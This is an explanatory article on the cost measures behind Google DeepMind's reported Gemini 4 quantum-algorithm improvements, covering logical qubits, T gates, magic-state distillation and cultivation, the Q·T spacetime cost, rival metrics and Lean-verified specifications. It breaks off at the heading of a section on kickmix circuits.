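# How Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 quantum algorithm results measured cost

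## What was announced, and the terms needed to follow it

The cost of a quantum algorithm is an estimate of the resources a quantum computer would need to run it. Quantum computers store and process information in quantum states, and researchers expect them to solve some problems in physics, chemistry and number theory that ordinary computers can't. Today's machines are too small and make too many errors for most of those problems, so algorithm designers estimate how much memory and how many operations a future machine would need, and they compare rival algorithms by these counts. An algorithm with lower counts can run on a smaller machine, so better algorithms, like better hardware, can make useful calculations possible sooner.

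In November 2026 the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and its sister group Google Quantum AI, which builds quantum processors, reported that AI agents had lowered such costs on five problems, in one case by a factor of 290. The agents ran on Gemini 4, Google's current family of AI models. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper with 25 authors submitted to the preprint server arXiv on 9 November, contains the full account. Three of them described the work for a wider public in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026), posted on Google DeepMind's blog on 23 November. The group also put its code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The release contains the exact problem statements, the new circuits and the library of definitions that the proofs rely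 on.

The researchers chose the problems and wrote a precise statement of each. Several teams of agents then looked for solutions that needed fewer resources and wrote proofs that these were correct, and a separate verifier rechecked the proofs. Teams shared verified results through a wiki and debated unproved ideas at "conferences". Shirobokov and colleagues traced the sources of the reduction in resources on the three scientific simulations when teams could use both the wiki and conferences. On average, 61% of the reduction, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from the wiki.

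### The five results

Two of the problems are general-purpose tools. Arcsin, the inverse sine, is an arithmetic routine that many quantum algorithms use to load numbers into quantum states. Parallel search is a version of Grover's algorithm, a 1996 method for finding a marked item in an unsorted collection. Grover's algorithm repeatedly queries an "oracle", a subroutine that recognises the marked item. The parallel version makes several queries at once, and each batch of simultaneous queries is one round.

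The other three are simulations of matter. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress hydrogen fuel until it ignites, and designers need to know the fuel's stopping power, the rate at which a fast charged particle loses energy as it passes through. The photochemistry problem concerns a light-sensitive molecule with 47 atomic nuclei and 187 electrons. Its nuclei and electrons move on similar timescales, so the simulation has to treat both as quantum objects. Cytochrome P450 enzymes break down most human medicines, and the task is to estimate the energies of Compound I, a short-lived form of the enzyme that drives the reactions.

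| Problem | What the algorithm does | Quantity compared | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsin | Computes an inverse sine | Logical qubits × T gates | 290 times |
| Fusion | Simulates a charged particle slowing down in hydrogen | Logical qubits × T gates | 11.8 times |
| Photochemistry | Simulates one femtosecond in the life of a molecule | Logical qubits × T gates | 8.22 times |
| Cytochrome P450 | Estimates the lowest energies of Compound I | Logical qubits × T gates | 2.49 times |
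| Parallel search | Finds a marked item | Expected rounds of oracle queries | up to 2.57 times |

Each reduction is the baseline, an earlier cost, divided by the new cost. A 290-fold reduction leaves about 0.3% of the baseline cost, and a 2.49-fold reduction leaves about 40%.

Shirobokov and colleagues round three of these figures in the abstract, to 12 times for fusion, 8 times for photochemistry and 2.5 times for cytochrome P450. The table has the more exact values from the body of the paper.

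The blog uses the term "computing cost" for the quantity behind most of the table. A Japanese news page, らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), reproduces the definition as "a metric that combines required qubits and operations". This metric is the spacetime cost, Q·T, which is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any moment multiplied by the total number of T gates. In the fusion simulation, the number of qubits fell by less than a quarter, from 5,650 to 4,338, so most of the 11.8-fold reduction in cost must come from using fewer T gates.

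Q·T does not measure running time. To calculate that, an engineer would also have to know how long one T gate takes on a particular machine and how many the machine can perform at once. The blog post nevertheless calls the arcsin result a "speedup", and the headline of 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a basic routine as running up to 290 times faster, although the attached summary adds that the results show only a lower demand for resources. Nobody timed the algorithms, and Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper*, more accurately describes the numbers as resource estimates for future machines.

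### Qubits, gates and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two, a superposition. Physicists write its state as

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

where |0⟩ and |1⟩ stand for the two definite states and the numbers α and β are their amplitudes. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Qubits can be single atoms, superconducting circuits or particles of light, as Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) explains in its introduction to the subject. The arithmetic is the same for all of them.

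Measuring a qubit in the state above gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The qubit is then left in the state matching the result, and the original amplitudes are lost. A group of n qubits has one amplitude for each string of n bits, or 2ⁿ in all, so 100 qubits have about 10³⁰ amplitudes. No ordinary computer can store that many numbers, and measuring all 100 qubits gives only 100 bits.

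A gate is an elementary operation on one, two or three qubits that changes the amplitudes in a fixed way. The X gate swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. The controlled-NOT gate, or CNOT, acts on two qubits and flips the second if the first is 1. The Hadamard gate creates superpositions:

- |0⟩ becomes (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2
- |1⟩ becomes (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2

After a Hadamard gate acts on |0⟩, a measurement would give 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the gate acts again before any measurement, the minus sign makes the two contributions to the amplitude of |1⟩ cancel, since one is +½ and the other is −½. The amplitude of |0⟩ receives +½ twice, so the qubit returns to |0⟩ with certainty. This cancelling and reinforcing is called interference, and quantum algorithms use it to make wrong answers unlikely.

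A circuit is a sequence of gates on a set of qubits, and designers write a quantum algorithm as a circuit when they want to count the resources it needs. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules that make quantum circuits need more resources than ordinary programs for the same function. The first is that a circuit cannot read its data without destroying the superposition. An ordinary program can check an intermediate value and skip the instructions it doesn't need, but a quantum circuit has to contain the gates for every case, and all of them count toward the total even when a case is rare. The second is that every gate must be reversible, so a circuit has no gate for overwriting or discarding a value it no longer needs.

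Intermediate values therefore pile up, and they need somewhere to go. An ancilla is a workspace qubit that starts at 0, holds such a value for a while and must be at 0 again when the routine ends. Tidiness is only part of the reason. Take the qubit that went through two Hadamard gates and came back to 0. Suppose that between the two gates a CNOT copies its value onto an ancilla. The pair is now in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and the second Hadamard gate turns this into

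½(|00⟩ + |10⟩ + |01⟩ − |11⟩)

where the first digit belongs to the original qubit. The two contributions that should cancel, |10⟩ and −|11⟩, now differ in the ancilla, so they are different states and both survive. A measurement of the original qubit gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The ancilla has spoiled the calculation although nobody ever looked at it. Had the circuit applied the CNOT once more before the second Hadamard gate, the ancilla would have gone back to 0 and the interference would have worked. Designers call this step uncomputing, and it costs gates like any other.

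### Logical qubits and T gates

A physical qubit is a single hardware device. According to Anthropic, today's quantum computers have hundreds to thousands of them. Stray heat, radiation or imprecise control can flip a qubit's value or change the sign of an amplitude, so long calculations need something more reliable.

Error correction protects one qubit's worth of information by spreading it over many physical qubits. With ordinary bits, a computer can store 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and if one of the three bits flips, a majority vote restores it. A quantum computer cannot read the three values, because that would destroy the superposition, but it can measure whether neighbouring qubits agree. The pattern of agreement locates the error without revealing the stored value. Practical codes must also catch changes of sign, and for long calculations they typically need hundreds of physical qubits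 or more to make one reliable logical qubit. A machine is fault-tolerant if it corrects errors faster than they build up.

Shirobokov and colleagues count only logical qubits, including the 4,338 in the new fusion circuit. The number of physical qubits needed to implement them would be far larger and would depend on the error-correcting code and the hardware.

Error correction also makes some gates harder to implement than others. Common codes easily handle the Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard gate and the CNOT. But The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Optimization Gets an AI Boost with AlphaTensor-Quantum* (2025) notes that ordinary computers can simulate Clifford gates efficiently, so a circuit made only of them offers no advantage over a conventional machine. Quantum computing needs at least one other kind of gate, and the standard choice is the T gate. It leaves |0⟩ unchanged and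 multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4), a rotation of 45 degrees in the complex plane. Two T gates in a row are equivalent to a Clifford gate, and eight return the qubit to its original state. Together, Clifford and T gates can approximate any operation on qubits to any desired precision.

T gates use most of the resources because common error-correcting codes need a specially prepared state for each one. The paper's main measure therefore counts T gates and leaves out Clifford gates.

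The Toffoli gate, used in nearly all quantum arithmetic, acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. It is not a Clifford gate, and in the paper it counts as four T gates.

### A circuit counted by hand

The logical AND of two bits is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. It is one of the simplest operations in an ordinary processor. A quantum circuit uses three qubits for it, with *a* and *b* holding the inputs and *c* starting at 0. One Toffoli gate, controlled by *a* and *b*, stores the result in *c*.

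| *a* | *b* | *c* before | *c* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs are still there afterwards, as reversibility requires. The circuit uses three qubits and one Toffoli gate, which counts as four T gates, so its spacetime cost is 3 × 4 = 12.

Now take the AND of three bits, *a*, *b* and *d*. The circuit needs the three inputs, an ancilla and an output qubit, five in all, and it can work like this:

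1. A Toffoli gate writes *a* AND *b* into the ancilla.
2. A Toffoli gate with the ancilla and *d* as its controls writes the final answer into the output.
3. A Toffoli gate on *a*, *b* and the ancilla repeats the first step, which flips the ancilla back to 0 wherever it was 1.

With the inputs 1, 1 and 0, for example, the ancilla changes to 1, the output stays at 0 because *d* is 0, and the ancilla returns to 0. The total is three Toffoli gates, or 12 T gates, and the spacetime cost is 5 × 12 = 60. Clearing the ancilla accounts for a third of that.

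The machine can clear the ancilla at lower cost by replacing the last Toffoli gate with a Hadamard gate on the ancilla, followed by a measurement. The outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the inputs are, so it reveals nothing about them and does not collapse their superposition. If the outcome is 0, the ancilla is clear and no correction is needed. If it is 1, the amplitudes of all states in which *a* and *b* are both 1 have changed sign. A two-qubit Clifford gate, the controlled-Z, reverses the sign change, and an X gate sets the ancilla to 0. Measurements and Clifford gates add nothing to the count. The circuit now has two Toffoli gates, or 8 T gates, so its cost is 5 × 8 = 40.

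That is a reduction of 1.5 times, calculated the same way as the 8.22 times for photochemistry. Both versions compute the same function with the same number of qubits. Whether the second would finish sooner depends on the machine, since it must wait for a measurement result before it can apply the correction. Shirobokov and colleagues also report clearing ancillas by measurement as one of the changes in the photochemistry simulation, where the circuit loads the coordinates of interacting particles into the ancillas.

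### What Lean checks

The two-bit circuit is easy to test because it has only four possible inputs. Gates act on each part of a superposition separately, so a circuit that handles all four inputs correctly, including the signs, also handles every superposition of them correctly. A circuit with 100 input bits would have about 10³⁰ possible inputs, too many to test one by one.

A mathematical proof can cover all cases at once, but long proofs written by people or AI models often contain mistakes. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean. A small program then checks every step, regardless of who or what wrote the proof, and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. Users have to trust this program, which many people have examined.

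For each of the five problems, the researchers wrote a specification, a fixed Lean file that defines what a solution must do and how to count its cost. For the two-bit example, the specification would require a circuit that takes |*a*, *b*, 0⟩ to |*a*, *b*, *a* AND *b*⟩ for all values of *a* and *b*, with a cost of at most 12. An agent has to submit the circuit with proofs that it meets both requirements, and Lean checks those proofs.

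Shirobokov and colleagues formalize the rule about ancillas by defining a clean subroutine as a program that, for every input whose workspace starts at 0, returns the workspace to 0 and acts on the remaining qubits exactly as the intended operation would. An agent that left out the third step of the three-bit circuit to save T gates could not prove that its circuit meets this definition, because the circuit would violate it whenever *a* and *b* are both 1.

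The theorems concern idealized circuits in which every gate is perfect. Real machines use error correction to keep their gates close to that ideal, but the count does not include the physical qubits and time that error correction requires.

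## 2017 to 2025: how the T gate became the unit of cost

Designers count T gates and ignore CNOTs because error correction makes T gates harder to perform. On an ideal quantum computer, a T gate would be no harder than a CNOT. Most published estimates assume an error-correction method called the surface code, which arranges physical qubits in a flat grid with connections only between neighbours and tolerates physical error rates of up to about 1%. Each logical qubit occupies a square patch of the grid, which the machine checks in rounds called code cycles. Estimates for superconducting hardware usually assume one microsecond per cycle. The code distance, *d*, describes the size of a patch, which needs about 2*d*² physical qubits. A larger distance makes the logical qubit more reliable.

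### Why Clifford gates are nearly free

*A Game of Surface Codes* (Litinski, 2018) described a procedure that removes the Clifford gates from a circuit before it runs. For example, suppose a circuit applies a Hadamard gate to a qubit, then a T gate, and then measures it. A T gate is a rotation about the Z axis, and a Hadamard gate swaps the Z and X axes. The machine can therefore rotate the qubit about the X axis first and apply the Hadamard gate afterwards, with the same effect. Applying a Hadamard gate directly before the measurement is equivalent to measuring along the X axis, so the machine can make that measurement and skip the Hadamard gate.

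The same trick works for every Clifford gate in a circuit of any size. Software moves the Clifford gates past the T gates one at a time, changing the axes of the rotations, until the final measurements absorb them. This leaves a list of T-type rotations, many of which act on several qubits jointly. In Litinski's fastest layout, the machine performs one such rotation per time step, however many qubits it involves. Each time step lasts about *d* code cycles, and extra Clifford gates add no steps.

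### What a T gate consumes

The surface code has no cheap way to apply a T gate directly. The machine instead prepares a separate qubit in a magic state,

(|0⟩ + ω|1⟩)/√2, where ω = e^(iπ/4),

and uses it to transfer the rotation to the data qubit. If the data qubit is in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, the transfer works as follows:

1. A CNOT, controlled by the data qubit, acts on the magic state. The pair is now in the state [α|0⟩(|0⟩ + ω|1⟩) + β|1⟩(|1⟩ + ω|0⟩)]/√2.
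2. The machine measures the second qubit. If the outcome is 0, the data qubit is in the state α|0⟩ + ωβ|1⟩, which is what a T gate would have produced.
3. If the outcome is 1, the data qubit is in the state ωα|0⟩ + β|1⟩. An S gate, a Clifford gate that multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by *i* = ω², changes this to ω(α|0⟩ + ωβ|1⟩). The common factor ω has no observable effect, so the result is again that of a T gate.

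The measurement destroys the magic state, so each T gate needs a new one. Making that state is the only hard part of the procedure.

A machine can quickly make a magic state that is about as unreliable as its physical gates. For two decades the most efficient known remedy was distillation, which turns many poor magic states into fewer good ones. The standard "15-to-1" protocol that Litinski describes takes 15 states, each with error probability *p*, and checks them against one another. If every check passes, the machine keeps one state with an error probability of about 35*p*³; otherwise it discards everything and starts again. Starting from *p* = 0.001, one round gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, and a second gives about 10⁻²¹ but uses at least 225 of the original states. Distillation also operates on logical qubits rather than physical ones, which Gidney, Shutty and Jones identify in *Magic state cultivation*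 (2024) as its main inefficiency.

### Two chemistry papers

In *Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers* (2016; journal publication 2017), Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues estimated what this would mean for a useful calculation on FeMoco, the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms where the enzyme nitrogenase converts nitrogen from the air into ammonia. The most compact version of their algorithm needed 111 logical qubits, 1.1 × 10¹⁵ T gates and 1.7 × 10¹⁵ Clifford gates. Assuming one T gate every 10 nanoseconds and negligible time for the Clifford gates, they estimated a running time of 130 days.

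The physical estimate was more lopsided, with about 99% of the qubits going to "T factories", the parts of the machine that distil magic states. With one error per thousand physical operations, the factories would need 180 million physical qubits, while the processor holding the 111 logical qubits would need 1.7 million. A faster version of the algorithm would cut the time to 110 hours, but it would use 28 times as many T gates and need over 166,000 factories.

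Any saving in T gates was clearly worth having. Babbush, Gidney and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding Electronic Spectra in Quantum Circuits with Linear T Complexity*, looked for it in the walk step, the block of gates that a simulation repeats. They found a walk step whose T count grows only in proportion to *N*, the number of orbitals that the electrons can occupy, plus a small logarithmic term. The number of repetitions grows as λ/ε, where λ is the sum of the absolute weights in the formula for the system's energy and ε is the permitted error. For electrons in molecules and materials, the leading term of the total is

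24√2 π *N*λ/ε

T gates, so halving the permitted error doubles the count.

Babbush and colleagues counted T gates because they estimated that preparing one magic state takes hundreds of thousands of physical qubits and, typically, over 100 rounds of error detection. To keep the machine small, a designer would prepare the states one at a time, and the machine would have time to run its Clifford gates while each state was being prepared. The running time is then roughly the number of T gates multiplied by the time to prepare one magic state. By this reasoning, the numbers of logical qubits and T gates largely determine the physical resources needed.

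Estimates for FeMoco show how many more qubits algorithm designers accepted to reduce the number of T gates. *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025) compares the original estimate of 111 logical qubits and roughly 10¹⁵ T gates with a later one of 1,137 logical qubits and 3.4 × 10⁸ T gates. The later estimate uses about ten times as many qubits but reduces the number of T gates by a factor of about three million.

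### Why a Toffoli gate costs four T gates

The textbook circuit for a Toffoli gate uses seven T gates. In *Halving the cost of quantum addition* (2017), Gidney reinterpreted an earlier construction by Jones that needs only four. The circuit writes the AND of two bits onto an ancilla, uses the result and then erases it. Gidney calls this a temporary logical-AND.

The ancilla starts as a magic state, which is the even superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 with one T gate already applied. Let *t* be its value, 0 in one branch of the superposition and 1 in the other, and let ⊕ denote addition in which 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. CNOTs place the values *t* ⊕ *a*, *t* ⊕ *b* and *t* ⊕ *a* ⊕ *b* on the three qubits. The circuit applies an inverse T gate, a rotation of −45 degrees that costs the same as a T gate, to each of the first two. It applies an ordinary T gate to the third, and further CNOTs restore the original values.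 With the rotation already in the magic state, each branch has turned by

45° × [*t* − (*t* ⊕ *a*) − (*t* ⊕ *b*) + (*t* ⊕ *a* ⊕ *b*)].

A Hadamard gate and an S gate on the ancilla finish the job.

| *a* | *b* | Rotation if *t* = 0 | Rotation if *t* = 1 | Final value of the ancilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −90° | +90° | 1 |

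In the first three rows the four rotations cancel, so the ancilla is still in the even superposition and the Hadamard gate turns it into |0⟩. In the last row the two branches are 180 degrees apart, so the ancilla is in the state −*i*(|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The Hadamard gate turns this into −*i*|1⟩, and the S gate removes the factor −*i*. The ancilla now holds *a* AND *b*, which took four T gates to compute, including the one in the magic state. A CNOT then copies the result onto the target qubit and the machine erases the ancilla, which completes the Toffoli gate.

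The erasure is the measurement trick from the three-bit example. It needs only a Hadamard gate, a measurement and sometimes a controlled-Z gate, so it uses no T gates. Gidney attributes the asymmetry to measurement, which is irreversible and which only the erasure can use. Running the first circuit backwards would also clear the ancilla, but it would use a net two T gates.

An *n*-bit adder computes a chain of carries, each needing an AND that the adder later erases. For over a decade, this had taken about 8*n* T gates, and Gidney's version needs about 4*n*. *Measurement-based uncomputation of quantum circuits for modular arithmetic* (2024) describes the same adder as using *n* Toffoli gates and *n* ancillas.

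Erasing an AND takes no T gates, but undoing a circuit built from ANDs sometimes does. *Sum-of-squares compilation of matrix-model dynamics for NISQ and fault-tolerant hardware* (2026) points out that an ordinary adder has already erased its carries by the time it finishes, so running it backwards means computing them again, with as many T gates as the first time. Gidney describes an exception, an adder that writes the sum into new qubits and leaves both inputs in place, so that undoing it takes no T gates.

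An existing proof shows that a single Toffoli gate needs at least four T gates. Gidney notes that the proof leaves open whether a large batch could average fewer than four each, though he suspects that it could not.

A disadvantage of the new adder is that it holds *n* extra ancillas while it works, when those qubits could be making magic states. Using the best factory designs of the time, Gidney estimated that an ancilla waiting through one measurement step displaces about 1/480 of a magic state. His adder therefore uses the equivalent of 4*n* + *n*²/480 magic states, against 8*n* for the older one. The two totals are equal at *n* = 1,920, and for longer numbers the older adder has the lower total, even though it uses more T gates. He cautioned that the crossover would move as factories and storage improved.

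### Multiplying qubits by T gates

Gidney's correction includes space as well as gates, and Litinski's layout leads to a general version of it. Let *Q* be the number of logical qubits and *T* the number of T gates, and suppose the machine consumes one magic state per time step.

- **Space.** The data qubits and the room needed to connect them take up about 2*Q* patches. At 2*d*² physical qubits each, that is 4*d*²*Q*.
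- **Time.** There are *T* steps of *d* code cycles. If a cycle lasts τ seconds, the total is *d*τ*T*.
- **Space × time.** The product is 4*d*³τ × *Q*·*T*.

The factor 4*d*³τ describes the machine, and *Q*·*T* describes the algorithm. When designers compare two algorithms on the same machine, the first factor cancels, leaving the ratio of their *Q*·*T* values.

Litinski and Nickerson (2022) give figures in *Active volume* that can test this. They assume that an algorithm for factoring a 2,048-bit number, the size of many RSA encryption keys, needs 6,200 logical qubits and 6.1 billion T gates. With *d* = 28 and a one-microsecond cycle, the formulas above give 19.4 million physical qubits and 47 hours, compared with the published estimate of 19 million and 48 hours.

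The product *Q*·*T* also affects reliability, since every logical qubit can fail in every cycle. A computation with a larger product has more chances to fail and may need a larger *d*. If it does, the cancellation is not exact, and the formula slightly understates the advantage of the algorithm with the smaller product. The formula also leaves out the space for the factories, which can be substantial when *Q* is small.

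Two hypothetical circuits illustrate what the product adds. Both solve the same problem on a machine with *d* = 25 and a one-microsecond cycle.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 100 | 5,000 |
| T gates | 10 billion | 100 million |
| Physical qubits, without factories | 250,000 | 12.5 million |
| Running time | 69 hours | 42 minutes |
| *Q*·*T* | 10¹² | 5 × 10¹¹ |

A needs 50 times fewer qubits than B, but B needs 100 times fewer T gates. Choosing by qubits alone would mean almost three days of running time, and choosing by T gates alone would require a machine 50 times as large. By *Q*·*T*, B is better by a factor of two. That is its advantage on a machine with 12.5 million physical qubits, which in 69 hours could run B 100 times in a row or 50 copies of A side by side, provided each copy had its own supply of magic states. However, *Q*·*T* doesn't show that a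 machine with one million qubits can run only A.

None of these counts determines the size of the physical machine. Beverland, Murali and colleagues (2022) treat that as a separate problem in *Assessing requirements to scale to practical quantum advantage*. They divide a quantum computer into layers, as engineers do with ordinary computers, with logical qubits and gates as the boundary between software and hardware. Programmers count the logical qubits and gates an algorithm needs, and hardware models convert those counts into physical requirements. For three applications (a quantum magnet, a catalyst and factoring), they found that a useful machine would need hundreds of thousands to millions of physical qubits.

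### Cultivation narrows the gap

Gidney, Shutty and Jones found a cheaper source of magic states in 2024. Distillation combines many encoded states, whereas cultivation improves a single one in three stages:

1. In the injection stage, the machine creates a magic state in a very small code, with little protection.
2. In the cultivation stage, it checks the state repeatedly, using physical gates, and gradually enlarges the code. If any check fails, it discards the state and starts again.
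3. In the escape stage, it quickly moves the finished state into a full-sized patch, because the small code could not preserve such a good state for long.

By one estimate, a cultivated magic state takes about as many physical gates as an equally reliable CNOT between two surface-code patches. In simulations with a physical error rate of one in a thousand, the method reached an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per state, using about a tenth of the space and time of earlier methods, but discarded 99% of its attempts. Halving the physical error rate lowered the error rate per state to 4 × 10⁻¹¹ and the share of discarded attempts to 90%.

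An error of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per T gate may be too high for the longest algorithms, since a run with 3 billion T gates would have about six errors on average. Designers can add one round of distillation after cultivation, and Gidney and colleagues suspect that better physical qubits will eventually make even that unnecessary. *The limits of magic-state cultivation* (2026) still ranks cultivation among the least resource-intensive known methods. It proves that the same mathematical condition determines whether distillation and cultivation tolerate faults, and that the two differ only in how the faults reach the code.

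The first estimates were somewhat optimistic. Mehta, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The practical cost of magic state cultivation*, point out that the simulations used a perfect measurement of the finished state to help choose which states to keep. On a real machine, that measurement would destroy the state. They developed a way to choose using only the information available on a real machine, and repeated the simulations. The space-time cost rose by 10% for an error of 10⁻⁷. It was about 3.7 times higher for 10⁻⁹, and about five times higher for a smaller protocol aimed at 2 × 10⁻⁶.

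Even so, the old reason for ignoring Clifford gates has weakened. If a magic state takes about as many resources as a CNOT, a circuit with a thousand CNOTs for every T gate could use most of its resources on the CNOTs, unless the machine absorbs them as Litinski proposed. The case for *Q*·*T* depends less on the resources needed to make magic states, because it assumes only that the machine consumes them one at a time while every logical qubit takes up space.

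### Factoring a 2,048-bit number

RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can factor the large numbers it uses, so researchers have repeatedly estimated what a quantum computer would need to factor them. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, lowered the estimate to under one million while assuming the same error rate, cycle time and grid of qubits.

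| Estimate | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | about 6,200 | 3 billion | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2024 | just over 1,000 | 2 trillion | not given | not given |
| Gidney, 2025 | 1,399 | 6.5 billion | under 1 million | under a week |

The main idea came from the paper in the middle row. Earlier algorithms stored intermediate results as long as the number to be factored. Chevignard and colleagues used short remainders and an approximate answer instead, which saved most of the qubits but multiplied the number of gates by several hundred. Gidney kept the small memory and removed over 99% of the extra gates. He shrank the physical machine further by storing idle qubits more densely and replacing the first stage of distillation with cultivation. His six factories take up about 11% of the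 machine.

The number of physical qubits fell by a factor of more than 20, but the product of logical qubits and Toffoli gates, *Q*·*T*, fell only by half, from about 1.9 × 10¹³ to 9.1 × 10¹². Before rounding up, Gidney's figures were 898,000 physical qubits for just under five days, or about 107 million qubit-hours, against 160 million in 2019. Most of the gain came from using fewer qubits for longer. *Q*·*T* hardly reflects this trade, which was very useful because a machine with a million qubits is far easier to build than one with 20 million.

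Gate counts from different papers may also not be directly comparable, even for the same algorithm. For the 2019 algorithm, Litinski and Nickerson give 6.1 billion T gates, while the table lists 3 billion Toffoli gates, which would come to 12 billion T gates at four per Toffoli.

### Rival measures and the machines they suit

Designers who expect qubits to be scarce can give them more weight. Gidney chose the parameters of his 2025 algorithm to minimise *q*³*t*, where *q* is the number of logical qubits and *t* the number of Toffoli gates. He called the cube an arbitrary way of favouring space. On a measure like this, circuit A in the invented example beats circuit B by a factor of 1,250, although B is better by a factor of two on the plain product. Shirobokov and colleagues use *Q*·*T* for the Gemini 4 results and cite Litinski for the cost of T gates, but they too expect early machines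 to run short of qubits before gates.

**T depth** is a better guide to running time on a machine with many factories. It is the number of layers of T gates in a circuit, where all the gates in a layer can run at once. Litinski compares three machines running the same circuit, so *Q*·*T* is the same for each. The circuit has 100 qubits and 100 million T gates in a million layers. A machine with one factory and 55,000 physical qubits would finish it in 4 hours, and one with eleven factories and 120,000 qubits would take 22 minutes. A machine with 330 million qubits could run a whole layer every microsecond and finish in one second.

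The circuit a designer prefers can depend on the measure used. An adder that passes its carries along one at a time uses few T gates, while other designs use more T gates in far fewer layers. The first is faster when magic states arrive slowly and the second when they are plentiful, so cultivation that uses few resources favours the second. For hardware that can run T gates in parallel, Shirobokov and colleagues suggest using the number of qubits multiplied by T depth as the measure.

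**Active volume** counts only the logical qubits that take part in each operation. In a 2,000-qubit computation made of small operations such as Toffoli gates, Litinski and Nickerson calculate that more than 99% of *Q*·*T* may come from idle qubits. They designed a machine that uses these idle qubits for other operations. It needs connections between distant qubits, which are easy to make with photons but much harder on a flat chip. A computation's active volume is the sum over all its operations, including Clifford gates. The active volume of the 2019 factoring algorithm is 44 times smaller than its *Q*·*T*. With the same number of physical qubits, such a machine could finish the algorithm in 54 minutes instead of 48 hours, provided that its control system reacts to measurements quickly enough.

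A thousand extra ancilla qubits that sit idle for most of a calculation add almost nothing to its active volume, whereas under *Q*·*T* they add a thousand to the total for every T gate. Part of a reported speedup can also come from the architecture. *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization* (2025) reports speedups of 278 and 427 times for FeMoco over two earlier versions of the calculation, and these combine a better algorithm with a switch to active-volume hardware.

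Some error-correcting codes use fewer physical qubits to store an idle logical qubit than to operate on an active one, so the two need to be counted separately. Quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes can pack many logical qubits into one block, usually with longer connections than the surface code needs. Gidney's 2025 design gets a similar effect on a flat grid by linking surface-code patches with additional checks. It uses 430 physical qubits for each idle logical qubit, held in "cold storage", and 1,352 for each active one. At its peak, the algorithm has 1,280 logical qubits in cold storage and 131 in active use. If every logical qubit needed 1,352 physical qubits, the machine would need about 2.1 million physical qubits instead of 898,000. For hardware like this, a count that treats every logical qubit alike overstates the physical qubits needed for algorithms with large, mostly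 idle memories.

**Physical qubits and hours** come closest to what an owner would pay for, and they include work that T counts miss. Gidney's time estimate for one 33-bit addition allows 800 microseconds to compute the sum and up to 800 more to uncompute one of the adder's inputs, a step that consumes no magic states. But such an estimate depends on the whole machine, including its error rate, its connections and the speed of its control electronics. Litinski and Nickerson's 48-hour estimate for factoring assumes superconducting qubits with a code cycle of one microsecond. Trapped ions are slower, and with a cycle of one millisecond the same circuit on the same number of qubits would take 5.4 years.

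## 2026 before November: checking AI-designed circuits by classical testing

A low gate count matters only if the circuit is correct, since leaving out necessary gates also lowers the count. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues recall in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026) that researchers often spent months optimising a single subroutine by hand and proving each step correct. AI agents propose circuits much faster than people can check them, so a search that relies on agents needs an automatic check.

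### Full simulation

The most general check is to simulate the circuit on an ordinary computer, which stores every amplitude and updates them gate by gate. An amplitude usually takes 16 bytes, so *n* qubits need 16 × 2ⁿ bytes, and each additional qubit doubles the memory.

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 18 petabytes |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ bytes |

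A good laptop can hold the 30-qubit state, but the 50-qubit state needs a million times as much memory. The state of the new fusion circuit, with 4,338 logical qubits, has about 10¹³⁰⁶ amplitudes.

Some circuits have a structure that allows shortcuts, but no known shortcut works for all of them. In July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a 15-minute quantum computation on 70 logical qubits that leading classical methods could not finish in a feasible time. Checking a circuit is harder than running it once, because a designer wants to know that it works for every input. Khattar and colleagues put the practical limit for checking a general circuit at roughly 40 qubits. The problem is QMA-complete, so researchers expect it to be hard even for quantum computers.

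Designers can also simulate a small version of a circuit, such as a 4-bit adder in place of a 33-bit one. That can expose design mistakes, but it can't rule out a fault that appears only at full size.

### Kickmix circuits

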